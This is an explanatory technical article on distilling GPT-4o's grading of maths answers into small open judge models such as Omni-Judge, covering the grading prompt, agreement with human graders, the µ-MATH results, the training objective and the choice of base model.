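# Training small open judge models to grade maths answers by imitating GPT-4o

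## What an answer-comparison judge does and why GPT-4o was copied into small models

An answer-comparison judge is a language model that decides whether another model's answer to a maths problem means the same as the stored answer. Researchers use such judges to score benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing models. A benchmark score is the share of problems a model gets right, so calculating it takes hundreds or thousands of decisions about whether, for instance, 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer. People do this reliably but slowly. Ordinary computer programs are much faster, but they reject many correct answers written in unfamiliar notation. From 2024, researchers had a strong commercial model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o, do the grading, and then trained a small model with freely downloadable weights to reproduce its decisions.

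Omni-Judge is the best-documented small judge of this kind. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) released it in *Omni-MATH*, along with a benchmark of the same name as the paper. The benchmark contains 4,428 text-only competition problems in more than 33 areas of mathematics, from introductory school contests up to the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o1-mini, answered 60.54% of them correctly. They made Omni-Judge by further training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to the *Omni-Judge* model card, the training set contained 17,618 examples of GPT-4o's grading.

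### The task

*AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) defines each case as a question q, a reference answer a*, a candidate response â and a label y, which is 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. The judge receives q, a* and â and outputs a verdict. If the verdict differs from y, the judge has made either a false rejection (a correct answer marked wrong) or a false acceptance (a wrong answer marked correct). Omni-Judge outputs a verdict of TRUE or FALSE, along with the final answer it found in the response and a short justification.

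The Omni-Judge model card gives an example in which the problem asks for the smallest positive integer n that makes √(100 + √n) + √(100 − √n) an integer. The reference answer is 6156, but the thirteen-step response ends at 9216. Omni-Judge extracts 9216 and outputs FALSE, with the justification that the two numbers do not match. The response's answer does make the expression an integer, 16, but 6156 is smaller and also works, giving 18. A solver has to work this out, whereas the judge is given the reference answer and only has to compare it with the response's answer.

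This is why a small model can plausibly grade problems that it could not solve. It still has to do some mathematics, though. For example, the grading prompt in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) includes the pair n(n+1)/2 and n²/2 + n/2, which look different until you multiply out the bracket.

Checking a proof is a much larger job than comparing answers, because every step counts. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a verifier commits a false acceptance if it passes a proof in which experts marked even one error, and it can also fail by rejecting a sound proof that skips a routine derivation. An answer-comparison judge checks only the final answer. In the short grading prompt from *SLMJury* (2026), the judge is explicitly instructed to disregard the reasoning, so a response that reaches the right number by a faulty argument scores as correct. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of grading errors,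 Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that this is a choice about what to reward, because for anyone who wants valid reasoning, such a response is a false acceptance. Gao and colleagues' annotators excluded proof problems and multi-part questions from the benchmark because both complicate the grading.

Scoring quality is also a different task from comparing answers. *CompassJudger-1* (Cao, Lam and colleagues, 2024) separates objective evaluation, where a question has a known answer, from subjective evaluation, where a grader weighs properties such as helpfulness or creativity and most questions have no known answer. Two careful people are much more likely to disagree about which of two essays is clearer than about whether 9216 equals 6156.

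Whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. Zhao and colleagues give the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. These are different numbers in an exact computation, but the first may be acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded value of π. The judge therefore needs the problem as well as the two answers, because comparing the expressions alone will sometimes give the wrong result, however good the algebra is.

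### Where rule-based matching falls short

Most maths benchmarks before Omni-MATH relied on rule-based matching. Models usually put their final answer in a "boxed" command in LaTeX, a typesetting language. A program finds the last box, tidies the notation and compares the contents with the reference answer, first as text and then as numbers or algebra. Gao and colleagues wrote such a matcher by adapting the evaluation code of Qwen2.5-Math, a family of maths models. Their matcher uses SymPy, an open-source algebra library, for most of the comparison.

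Many of a rule-based checker's failures are trivial. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that one rejected, including "f(x)=2x" where the reference had a space between the 2 and the x, and an interval ending in ∞ where the reference had +∞. A programmer can patch each of these, but units and context take more work. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) mentions "3 hours" against "180 minutes", and 0.5π against 90° in geometry.

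One case from the Omni-MATH paper is hard to handle by patching a program that compares only formulas, because the two answers are equivalent only under a condition stated in the problem. The problem asks for all positive integers m for which some prime p never divides nᵐ − m, whatever integer n is. The reference answer is "m ≠ 1" and the response concludes "m ≥ 2". For arbitrary numbers these conditions differ, since 0, −3 and 1/2 all satisfy the first and fail the second. But the problem restricts m to positive integers, so both answers describe the set 2, 3, 4 and so on. GPT-4o gave the verdict TRUE and explained it this way.

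In another of the paper's cases, the reference answer lists four solutions of an equation, each a group of four numbers, and the response lists the same four solutions in a different order with extra alignment markup. The order of the numbers within each solution matters, but the order of the solutions doesn't. A rule can handle this if someone has specified which lists are ordered.

To see how often this problem might arise, Gao and colleagues sampled 200 Omni-MATH problems and sorted the answers by format. Rules can easily extract 148 of the answers (74%): 95 plain numbers, 51 single formulas and 2 tuples (ordered lists). Of the other 52, 34 were free text and the rest were functions or combinations of several formulas or functions.

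### Rules and GPT-4o on the same answers

Counting answer formats shows only where rules might fail. Gao and colleagues also used their matcher and GPT-4o to grade o1-mini's answers to all 4,428 problems, and counted how often the two grades agreed.

| | GPT-4o accepts | GPT-4o rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules accept | 2,053 | 66 | 2,119 |
| Rules reject | 545 | 1,764 | 2,309 |
| Total | 2,598 | 1,830 | 4,428 |

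GPT-4o accepted 2,598 answers, and the rules rejected 545 of those, which is 21%. The effect on the benchmark score is large. By these counts o1-mini gets 47.9% of the problems right under the rules and 58.7% under GPT-4o. (The second figure is a little below the 60.54% in the paper's main results, so the two cannot come from an identical set of verdicts.)

The 21% is calculated by taking GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, but some of the 545 may be answers it wrongly accepted. Most are probably correct answers that the rules missed, since GPT-4o matched human graders on 98 of 100 cases in a separate check. Of the 66 disagreements in the other direction, which Gao and colleagues initially read as GPT-4o's mistakes, 30 were parsing failures in which the program extracted nothing from either answer and declared the two empty strings equal. Some of the remaining 36 were debatable, for example where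 GPT-4o objected that the answer left out a condition.

Other groups have also found that rule-based matchers rarely accept wrong answers but reject many correct ones, though the share they reject varies widely. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested three common matchers on four maths datasets, using GPT-4o's labels as the standard. More than 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on a harder dataset. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), which covers physics, engineering and other subjects as well as maths, rules accepted only 22.2% of a sample of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash had accepted. In *StudyBench* (2026), rules accepted 739 answers and a language model then recovered 1,753 more from the rejects, so the rules had caught just under 30% of the total, assuming every answer they accepted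 was right.

Part of this loss depends on how the checker is built. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. A team that gets 21% false rejections from one matcher might therefore do much better with another. Strictness also helps prevent false acceptances. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a strict symbolic checker made no false acceptances in 400 responses, but in an estimated 8.7% of all graded responses, either the checker rejected a correct answer or the reference itself was defective. The closest figure for o1-mini on Omni-MATH is 545 out of 4,428, or 12.3%.

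Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that the rules missed more of the correct answers from stronger models. They attributed this to complex problems that only those models could solve. Because the loss is uneven, it can change the models' ranking as well as lower their scores, which is a problem for a benchmark meant to separate the best models.

### The part that rules can grade

Gao and colleagues used the comparison to identify a subset of problems, Omni-MATH-Rule, that a rule-based program can grade well enough. They began with the 3,817 problems where the matcher and GPT-4o had agreed about o1-mini's answer, and set aside the 611 where they had not. Agreement on a rejection is weak evidence, because the matcher may have rejected the answer for its format and GPT-4o for its content. They therefore applied a stricter filter that removed problems whose answers were open-ended text, functions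 or multi-part formulas, which left 2,925. Two PhD students then checked each problem. The 56 on which they disagreed were removed, along with some whose answers were tuples or complicated formulas. The final split was 2,821 problems that rules can grade and 1,607 that they cannot.

That is 64% of the benchmark, less than the 74% in the sample of 200. The method accounts for some of the difference, since a problem with a simple numerical answer could drop out just because o1-mini wrote its response oddly.

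Rule-based grading on the subset of 2,821 problems ranked seven models in the same order as GPT-4o's grading on the full set, and no model's score differed by more than 1.7 percentage points between the two. A team that only wants to know which of two models is ahead may not need a judge model. The judge is for grading the other 1,607 problems, more than a third of the benchmark, including those whose answers are sentences or functions.

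### Copying the teacher

GPT-4o graded all 4,428 problems for the paper's main results. Distillation can produce similar verdicts without calling GPT-4o every time. A large model, the teacher, produces outputs for many examples, and a smaller model, the student, trains on those examples until its own outputs resemble the teacher's. For a judge, each example contains a problem, a reference answer and a response, and the output to imitate is GPT-4o's verdict with its justification. Because no person has to label anything at this stage, tens of thousands of examples are affordable, but the teacher's errors also enter the training data with nothing to distinguish them from its correct verdicts.

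The most common motive is cost. Gao and colleagues evaluated 15 models, which takes more than 66,000 verdicts in total if each model goes through the benchmark once. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, estimated that using GPT-4 to evaluate model variants in four sizes on 1,000 test cases could cost over $2,000. They also objected that researchers can't see a commercial model's inner workings and that users have no control over the provider's changes to it. Such changes matter especially for a benchmark, because scores from March and September are comparable only if the same grader produced both.

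A model's weights don't change once they are downloaded. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a judge that runs locally on fixed hardware and software and always picks its most probable next word, which makes its output almost deterministic. That judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Omni-Judge is a further-trained version of the same model. Gao and colleagues mention only Omni-Judge's public access and low cost, but its open weights also keep it stable.

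Another way to save money is to call a commercial model less often. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) grades maths answers with a symbolic matcher and uses a commercial model, gpt-5.6-luna, only when the reference answer is a free-form description that no matcher can verify. The provider still controls the model that grades those answers.

Researchers were already training small judges on larger models' output before 2024. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of responses and trained a model to pick the better one, considering clarity and conciseness as well as correctness. *JudgeLM* (2023) used GPT-4's judgments of open-ended answers. Prometheus learned from GPT-4's feedback to give scores from 1 to 5 against a rubric that the user supplies. It is the closest of the three to a maths judge in form, because its inputs include a reference answer, but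 that answer is an example of what earns a 5, and a response can differ from it and still score well. All three judges rate or rank quality. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested them and a fourth, Auto-J, and found that each did best on the grading scheme it had trained on and was much less accurate on the others.

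## Instructing the teacher and checking its grades against human graders

Gao and colleagues trained Omni-Judge on GPT-4o's grades, so the quality of its training data depends on their instructions to GPT-4o and how accurately GPT-4o graded. Their prompt, printed in an appendix, sets the standard for a correct answer and the layout of each grade. They also had people grade 100 responses and compared those grades with GPT-4o's.

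### The grading prompt

The prompt is written as if by a teacher who has some high-level maths problems and a student's answer to mark. The "student" here is the model being tested, not the small model that learns from GPT-4o. GPT-4o has to decide whether the student's answer means the same as the reference answer, even if the wording or format differs.

The teacher role may have very little effect. Gao and colleagues used the same "I am a teacher" opening in two other prompts, for rating the problems' difficulty and sorting them by subject, and they report no test of the grading prompt without it. The instruction about meaning matters more, because it discourages GPT-4o from rejecting an answer for its notation, as rule-based matchers often do. But GPT-4o has to decide what counts as "the same meaning". The prompt has no rule about rounded decimals or missing units, for example.

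GPT-4o replies with a short report in three fields. It copies the answer it found in the response under "Student Final Answer", writes TRUE or FALSE under "Equivalence Judgement", and briefly explains why under "Justification". Anyone reading the report can see which expression GPT-4o graded, so it is easy to spot when it graded the wrong one. TRUE or FALSE verdicts are easy to count, but GPT-4o can't mark a case as unclear, so a debatable answer looks just like an obvious one. A person can check the justification, but GPT-4o can't use it to reach the verdict because it writes the verdict first.

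The fixed headings also let a program read the reports. The code on the *Omni-Judge* model card looks for the same three fields in Omni-Judge's output and treats a report it can't parse as an error. Every GPT-4o report has to end with the line "=== report over ===". The paper doesn't explain this marker, but a program can use it to tell a finished report from one that was cut off.

Three rules in the prompt determine how strict the grading is. One is to treat the reference answer as always correct. GPT-4o solved only 30.49% of Omni-MATH's problems, so if it had trusted its own answers, it would have overruled good references most of the time. The drawback is that GPT-4o won't catch a wrong reference and will mark a tested model's correct answer to that problem wrong.

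The prompt also tells GPT-4o to mark an answer FALSE if it contains even a minor mistake. This prevents partial credit, which would be awkward on a benchmark that counts each problem as right or wrong. An answer that lists three of four solutions therefore fails. But the prompt doesn't define a minor mistake, and the rule can conflict with the instruction to look past wording and format. A missing condition, for example, could be a slip in the writing or a real error. This rule may explain why GPT-4o objected to missing conditions in some of its disagreements with the rule-based matcher.

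GPT-4o also has to compare only what is in the response's answer box and ignore the steps before it. This keeps it from rejecting a right answer because of a clumsy step and spares it from following a long competition solution. But the rule also lets faulty arguments through and excludes anything the tested model wrote just outside the box, such as a restriction on a variable. GPT-4o seems to have applied the rule loosely. In the "m ≥ 2" case from the previous section, it accepted a response that, as printed, ends with a line of bold text and no box.

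### The worked cases

The prompt also contains worked examples, each with a problem, a response and the report that GPT-4o should write. One problem asks how many four-digit numbers beginning with 1 have exactly two identical digits. The response gives 216 but the reference answer is 432, so the verdict is FALSE. The response counted only the 216 numbers in which the repeated digit is 1 and missed the 216 in which it is another digit. The justification explains this omission, even though the prompt tells GPT-4o that it needn't consider the intermediate steps.

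In another case, the problem is about a game and the answers are sentences. The reference answer is that there is no winning strategy because the game can go on forever, while the response's answer is that a player called Susana has one. This shows GPT-4o how to compare two claims stated in words.

In the remaining case, the response never reaches a final answer, so the report gives the student's answer as "None" and the verdict as FALSE. Such responses were likely because Gao and colleagues limited most tested models to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response, which could cut off a long solution before its conclusion. Without an example to follow, GPT-4o might have finished the argument itself or taken a number from the working as the answer. However, a model that ran out of space gets the same zero as one that was wrong, so the benchmark partly rewards brevity.

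All three cases have the verdict FALSE. The paper shortens the cases it prints, and the full prompt may contain others. If it doesn't, GPT-4o saw no example of a correct answer in unfamiliar notation, even though recognising such answers is the main reason to use a language model for grading. The imbalance might also have made GPT-4o more likely to reject answers.

Omni-Judge seems to have learned some of the prompt's wording. The justification in the 216 case ends with the conclusion that the student's answer does not "share the same meaning as the reference answer". The justification on Omni-Judge's model card for rejecting 9216 ends with the same phrase.

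### The human check

Gao and colleagues took their 100 responses from three tested models: DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Qwen2.5-MATH-72b-Instruct and GPT-4o itself. The responses were to 100 different problems, covering all difficulty levels. Two PhD students and two master's students graded 50 responses each, so every response got two human grades. The two grades matched on 97 responses, and the graders settled the other three by discussion. GPT-4o's verdict matched the final human grade on 98 responses, and Omni-Judge's on 86.

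GPT-4o therefore agreed with the final grades about as often as two people agreed with each other. But the 98% comes from only 100 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 93% to 99%. GPT-4o's error rate could therefore be from under 1% to about 7%, which over 4,428 problems means between about 25 and 310 wrong verdicts for each tested model.

Most of the 100 responses were probably wrong. The three models scored 25.8%, 30.5% and 36.2% on the whole benchmark, so a similar sample would have about 31 correct responses and 69 wrong ones. A judge that always answered FALSE would then have scored about 69%. The paper doesn't report whether GPT-4o's two errors were false rejections or false acceptances. If both were false rejections, GPT-4o rejected about 6% of the correct answers. That rejection rate would matter much more for o1-mini, which gets most of the problems right and wasn't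 part of the check.

The human graders were told to rely mostly on the reference answer rather than their own view of the problem. GPT-4o had nearly the same rule, so the check measures how well GPT-4o compares responses with the reference. If a reference was wrong, GPT-4o and the graders would probably both reject a correct response, and the check would count that as agreement.

The check also revealed a fault in the prompt that sometimes led GPT-4o to mistake the student's answer for the reference answer. GPT-4o could then use the student's answer in both places, compare it with itself and return TRUE, whatever the reference is. Swapping the two answers would be harmless, because their order doesn't affect whether they are equal.

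Gao and colleagues blamed the prompt's formatting and fixed the fault by changing the format of the worked cases, but they don't describe the change. The printed prompt may show the new format. It tags each worked case as an example and puts the response to be graded at the end, with separate headings for the question, the reference answer and the student's solution. It could still cause confusion because it uses both "reference answer" and "ground truth answer" for the same thing.

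The fault's effect on the 98% figure is unclear. The paper uses the fault to explain the three disagreements between the human graders, but a misreading by GPT-4o can't make two people disagree unless they are looking at its reports. The fault more likely explains cases where GPT-4o and the graders differed. The paper also doesn't say whether the 98% was measured before or after the repair. If it was measured after, and the researchers used the same 100 responses to find the fault and to test the new prompt, the figure is probably slightly too high.

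### A test built to be hard for judges

GPT-4o did much worse on µ-MATH, a test for judges from December 2024. In *U-MATH*, Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues (2024) released it alongside a separate set of 1,100 problems from American university courses. For µ-MATH they chose 271 problems that their experts considered hard to grade, and collected a response to each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama-3.1 8B, for a total of 1,084 cases. They labelled a response correct if an algebra program found its answer equal to the reference. They didn't trust the program's rejections, about 40% of the total, so experts labelled those by hand.

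The main measure in µ-MATH is macro F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for correct responses and one for incorrect responses. The F1 score for correct responses is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the responses a judge accepted that were correct, and recall R is the share of the correct responses that it accepted. This score is low if either P or R is low. The F1 score for incorrect responses is calculated in the same way from the judge's rejections. A judge can't do well on macro F1 by always giving the more common verdict. If it answered FALSE every time, its F1 for correct responses would be 0, so its macro F1 could not exceed 50%.

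GPT-4o accepted 70.1% of the correct responses, and 85.1% of the responses it accepted were correct, which gives an F1 of 76.9%. It rejected 85.9% of the incorrect responses, and 71.3% of its rejections were right, for an F1 of 77.9%. Its macro F1 was therefore 77.4%.

| Judge | Macro F1 | Correct responses accepted | Incorrect responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 52.0% | 48.7% | 55.9% |
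| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 74.0% | 80.9% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 70.1% | 85.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.5% | 78.5% | 84.7% |
| o1 | 90.1% | 91.4% | 88.6% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did best overall, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best among the models that don't reason at length before answering. GPT-4o's errors were mostly rejections of correct answers. Chernyshev and colleagues found the same tendency in other commercial models without extended reasoning, while the Qwen models, especially those specialised in maths, tended to accept wrong answers. They point out that more data can't remove this systematic error. At GPT-4o's µ-MATH error rates, a tested model that really solved 60% of the problems would score about 48%, however many problems there were.

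GPT-4o's figures imply that about 53% of the µ-MATH responses were correct and that it graded about 77% of them all correctly, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the gap between 98% and 77.4%. Chance in the Omni-MATH sample doesn't explain it either, because 77% is too far below 93%. The different mix of correct and incorrect responses explains a little of the gap, because GPT-4o is better at recognising incorrect ones. If only 31% of the µ-MATH responses had been correct, GPT-4o would have graded about 81% correctly at the same error rates.

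Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of problems. The Omni-MATH sample covers all levels of difficulty, but those levels measure how hard a problem is to solve, not how hard it is to compare two answers. An Olympiad problem that few people can solve may have the answer 7, which is easy to check. For µ-MATH, experts picked problems that were hard to grade. Calculus has plenty of these. For example, the integral of 2 sin x cos x can be written as sin²x + C or −cos²x + C, and both are right because sin²x and −cos²x differ by a constant.

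University problems also tend to ask for several things at once. In one example from Chernyshev and colleagues, a particle moves along a line, and the solver must find its velocity, its acceleration and the times when it speeds up or slows down. A response counts as correct only if every part is right and complete. The Omni-MATH annotators had removed multi-part questions.

The 98% agreement with human graders is a better guide to Omni-Judge's training data than the µ-MATH result, because GPT-4o was grading answers to Omni-MATH problems in both cases. But it averages over easy and hard comparisons. In the sample of 200 Omni-MATH problems, 26% had answers that rules can't easily extract, and these are the answers that most need a judge. If the same share applied to the 100 responses, and both of GPT-4o's errors were in that group, its error rate there was 2 in 26, or 8%. With so few cases,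 the 95% interval extends up to about 24%, so the human check can't rule out an error rate on these answers like the one on µ-MATH.

The prompt also affects how well a model grades. The judges in µ-MATH reasoned before giving a verdict, and the figures above are for a prompt with explicit steps. With a simpler instruction to think step by step, macro F1 fell to 74.2% for GPT-4o and 69.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but rose from 61.0% to 68.2% for Llama-3.1 70B. GPT-4o's 98% was also obtained with one particular prompt. Both tests include GPT-4o's own responses, but this seems to be less of a concern. Chernyshev and colleagues saw no noticeable effect from self-grading, and GPT-4o's macro F1 was 77.5% on its own responses, almost the same as on the full set.

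Both tests are now dated, since they cover models from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025, and o1 had already cut GPT-4o's shortfall on µ-MATH by more than half. They are still useful as a record of how well Omni-Judge's teacher could grade. µ-MATH also gives an idea of how much the student had to improve. Llama-3.1 8B, the model that Gao and colleagues trained, scored 52.0%, while tossing a coin would give about 50%. Some of its errors were probably failures to give a clear verdict, which µ-MATH counts as wrong. The prompt with explicit steps made such failures more common in Llama models.

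## Building the training set and fine-tuning the small model

Gao and colleagues built the training set for Omni-Judge from the reports GPT-4o wrote when scoring the benchmark. They paired each report with its problem, reference answer and response, then fine-tuned small Llama models to write similar reports. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on examples of a particular task.

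### Omni-Judge's data

The training examples use responses from five tested models: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, o1-preview and o1-mini. One response from each model to each of the 4,428 problems would make 22,140 examples. Gao and colleagues used roughly 22,000 in total: 17,618 for training, about 2,200 for validation (checks during development) and about 2,200 for the final test. They don't explain the shortfall, but GPT-4o may have failed to write a usable report on some responses.

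No problem appears in more than one of these sets. If the training and test sets had both contained responses to the same problem, Omni-Judge could have memorised that GPT-4o accepts "m ≥ 2" for it and repeated that verdict in the test without comparing answers.

The test problems are still similar to the training problems, since more than half of Omni-MATH (2,281 problems) comes from one competition, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. At five examples per problem, the 17,618 training examples cover about 3,500 problems, or 80% of the benchmark, so anyone who uses Omni-Judge to grade Omni-MATH itself is mostly grading answers to problems the judge was trained on.

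The *Omni-Judge* model card lists a test set of 2,220 examples and an agreement rate for each tested model. The rates for five of the models are consistent with 421, 451, 451, 447 and 450 responses, which add up to 2,220. The card also gives results for three models that contributed nothing to the training data. Their rates are consistent with another 1,349 responses in total, so the overall agreement rate of 91.26% covers 3,569 responses.

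Neither the paper nor the card gives the share of TRUE labels, but the five models' benchmark scores allow an estimate. GPT-4o accepted 24.16% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, 25.78% from DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 33.22% from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 52.55% from o1-preview and 60.54% from o1-mini, an average of 39%. If the training set has the same mix, it contains about 6,900 TRUE labels and 10,700 FALSE ones, and a judge that always answered FALSE would agree with GPT-4o about 61% of the time.

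The two o1 models wrote 40% of the responses but about 58% of those labelled TRUE. Omni-Judge could therefore learn to accept responses that read like o1's, whatever their answers are. But accepting every o1 response and rejecting all others would match GPT-4o in about 66% of cases, only five percentage points more than always answering FALSE.

Few of the training examples are correct answers in a form that rules reject, the cases where a judge model is most needed. The rule-based matcher rejected 21% of the o1-mini answers that GPT-4o accepted. At that rate, about 1,450 of the 17,618 training examples would be such cases. The real number is probably lower, because matchers tend to reject fewer correct answers from weaker models. Many of the other examples teach easier skills, such as finding the final answer in a long response and noticing that two numbers differ.

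### What one example looks like

The 6156 case on the *Omni-Judge* card has all the parts of a training example. But the card uses it to demonstrate the finished model, so Omni-Judge wrote the report in it, and the case may not have been in the training data. The table shortens the response and the justification.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input: problem | Find the smallest positive integer n that makes √(100 + √n) + √(100 − √n) an integer |
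| Input: reference answer | 6156 |
| Input: response | Calls the expression k and squares it, giving 200 + 2√(10000 − n) = k². Rejects k = 15, accepts k = 16, and concludes that n = 10000 − 28² = 9216 |
| Output: final answer | 9216 |
| Output: verdict | FALSE |
| Output: justification | 9216 doesn't match 6156. The response works through the problem in detail but reaches a wrong result, so the two answers don't mean the same |

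The response mistakenly chooses the smallest k that works. Rearranging its equation gives n = 10000 − ((k² − 200)/2)², so a larger k gives a smaller n over the possible values of k. The right choice is k = 18, which gives n = 6156, because k = 20 gives n = 0, which isn't positive. Omni-Judge can reach its verdict without identifying this mistake.

### The training objective

Gao and colleagues treat judging as a form of instruction following, in which the model has to write the whole report. They don't print a formula, but the standard way to train a model for this is to minimise the next-token loss. For one example, the loss is

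ℓ(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the input, which consists of the instructions, the problem, the reference answer and the response. The tokens of GPT-4o's report are y₁, y₂ and so on, and the sum runs over every position t in the report. The student's parameters are θ. The term p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ) is the probability that the student assigns to the token GPT-4o wrote next, given the input and the report so far. The logarithm is natural. Training changes θ in small steps to reduce the average of ℓ(θ) over the 17,618 examples.

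Suppose GPT-4o's verdict is FALSE and that word is a single token. The verdict adds 0.11 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the student gives it a probability of 0.1. In the second case, the training step pushes the student harder towards FALSE. The same calculation applies to each token of the extracted answer and the justification.

The loss has no separate term for mathematical correctness, so if GPT-4o wrongly wrote FALSE, the loss falls as the student becomes more confident in FALSE. The student also learns only from GPT-4o's text, with no measure of how confident GPT-4o was, so a borderline verdict counts as much as an obvious one.

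The verdict is also a very small part of what the student has to predict. In the 6156 case, the justification is 55 words long and the verdict is one word. Unless the researchers gave the verdict extra weight, most of the loss comes from the rest of the report.

### Known and unpublished settings

According to the *Omni-Judge* card, training lasted two epochs, or passes through the data, so the model processed about 35,000 examples, counting repeats. Gao and colleagues included one worked example in the input to improve the results. The card's sample code always picks the most probable next token and limits the report to 300 tokens.

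The published description of Omni-Judge doesn't include the learning rate (the size of each training step), the batch size (the number of examples per step) or the maximum input length. It also doesn't specify whether all 8 billion parameters were trained or only a small add-on, or whether the loss included the input tokens. Another team can run Omni-Judge from its published weights, but would have to guess these settings to repeat the training.

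### Three base models

Gao and colleagues trained three versions of the judge, each from a different Llama model, and compared them on the 3,569 cases.

| Base model | Reports a program could read | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 98.99% | 45.50% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99.89% | 89.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.94% | 91.26% |

Llama-3.1-8B was chosen as the base model because it had the highest agreement. It led Llama-3-8B by 54 cases, but each base model has only one result, so some of that lead could be chance variation between training runs. Both models beat Llama-2 by more than 40 points, which is far too large a gap to come from such variation.

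The eight tested models' scores suggest that about 35% of the labels were TRUE, so always answering FALSE would have given about 65% agreement with GPT-4o, well above Llama-2's 45.5%. Llama-2 seems to have answered TRUE almost every time on most models' responses, because its agreement with GPT-4o was close to the share of answers GPT-4o accepted. It agreed on 63.1% of o1-mini's answers, where GPT-4o accepted 60.5%, and on 31.1% of NuminaMath-72B's, where GPT-4o accepted 28.5%. The clear exception is Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-2 agreed with GPT-4o on 73.6% of its answers although GPT-4o accepted only 24%, so Llama-2 must have rejected many of them.

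Llama-2 had therefore learned to write a report with a verdict in the right place, but the verdict had little to do with whether the answers matched. Gao and colleagues conclude that models tend to learn the format first, in line with earlier research on fine-tuning. This is partly because every GPT-4o report has the same headings in the same order. The loss on every example therefore trains the student to predict the same heading tokens, which it can learn to do without using the problem.

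The verdict varies from one example to the next, but about 39% of verdicts are TRUE. Without using the input, a student can learn to predict TRUE with that probability every time, which gives an average verdict loss of −0.39 log 0.39 − 0.61 log 0.61, or about 0.67. Perfect judgement would lower the loss by only that amount, which is small compared with the reduction from learning dozens of predictable words. It would also require the student to learn which features make two mathematical expressions equivalent. The justification is easier to predict because it comes just after GPT-4o's verdict, and stock phrases about matching or not matching follow from that verdict.

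On this account, fine-tuning can teach almost any model the layout, but much of the mathematical ability has to come from the base model. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that the base model needs either some knowledge of the field or the ability to learn what the training is meant to teach. Llama-2 may also have been held back by its input limit of 4,096 tokens, half that of Llama-3-8B. A worked case plus a long response could take up much of that space. If the researchers cut off long inputs, Llama-2 may sometimes have had to judge an answer that was missing from its input.

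The comparison doesn't include the base models before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how much of the 91.26% comes from training on GPT-4o's reports and how much from what Llama-3.1-8B could already do. Llama-3.1-8B's 52.0% macro F1 on µ-MATH suggests that the training added a lot, but µ-MATH is a harder test. All three base models are general-purpose Llama models, and Gao and colleagues report no judge built on a maths model such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved more Omni-MATH problems than GPT-4o did.

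### From extracting answers to judging them

Other researchers had GPT-4 or GPT-4o label the data, but had people correct some of the labels before training. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) did this to train models that only find the final answer in a response. Programs often extract answers badly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2% with three popular evaluation tools, and 80.2% when xFinder extracted the answers.

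xFinder reads the question, the response and a description of the possible answers. It outputs the final answer, or a note that there is no valid one. To make its 26,900 training examples, GPT-4 extracted each answer twice, using different prompts. People then relabelled every example on which the two attempts differed, as well as all the maths questions. On tasks that weren't in the training data, the smallest xFinder model, with 0.5 billion parameters, extracted 93.42% of answers correctly. The best of the existing tools managed 74.38%.

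Extracting the answer is most of the work in a multiple-choice test, because a program then only has to compare the extracted letter with the correct one. In maths, even if xFinder extracted n²/2 + n/2 correctly, another program would still have to check that it equals n(n+1)/2.

Several of the same researchers then trained models to make that comparison too. For *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 191,600 responses from 19 language models to questions from 24 datasets. They varied the prompts by including or omitting worked examples, a request to think step by step and instructions on how to state the answer, so the responses differ in format as well as content. Some are more than 6,000 characters long.

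They selected 36,941 of these for training, and GPT-4o labelled each one twice, using a different prompt each time. Both prompts told it to reason before giving a verdict, but one listed special rules, such as what to do when a response contains several answers, while the other set out steps for comparing the response with the reference. People labelled the examples on which GPT-4o's two verdicts differed, along with the more challenging maths problems. They don't report how many examples this covered. People also labelled every example in the two sets used to test the judges.

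The eight annotators followed written rules, some of which cover cases where mathematics alone doesn't determine the grade. If a response gives one answer and then calculates another, the later one counts. A response that never settles on an answer counts as wrong. If a long response is cut off during its final check, a clear answer given earlier still counts. Annotators could skip an expression they couldn't assess and leave it for a more qualified colleague.

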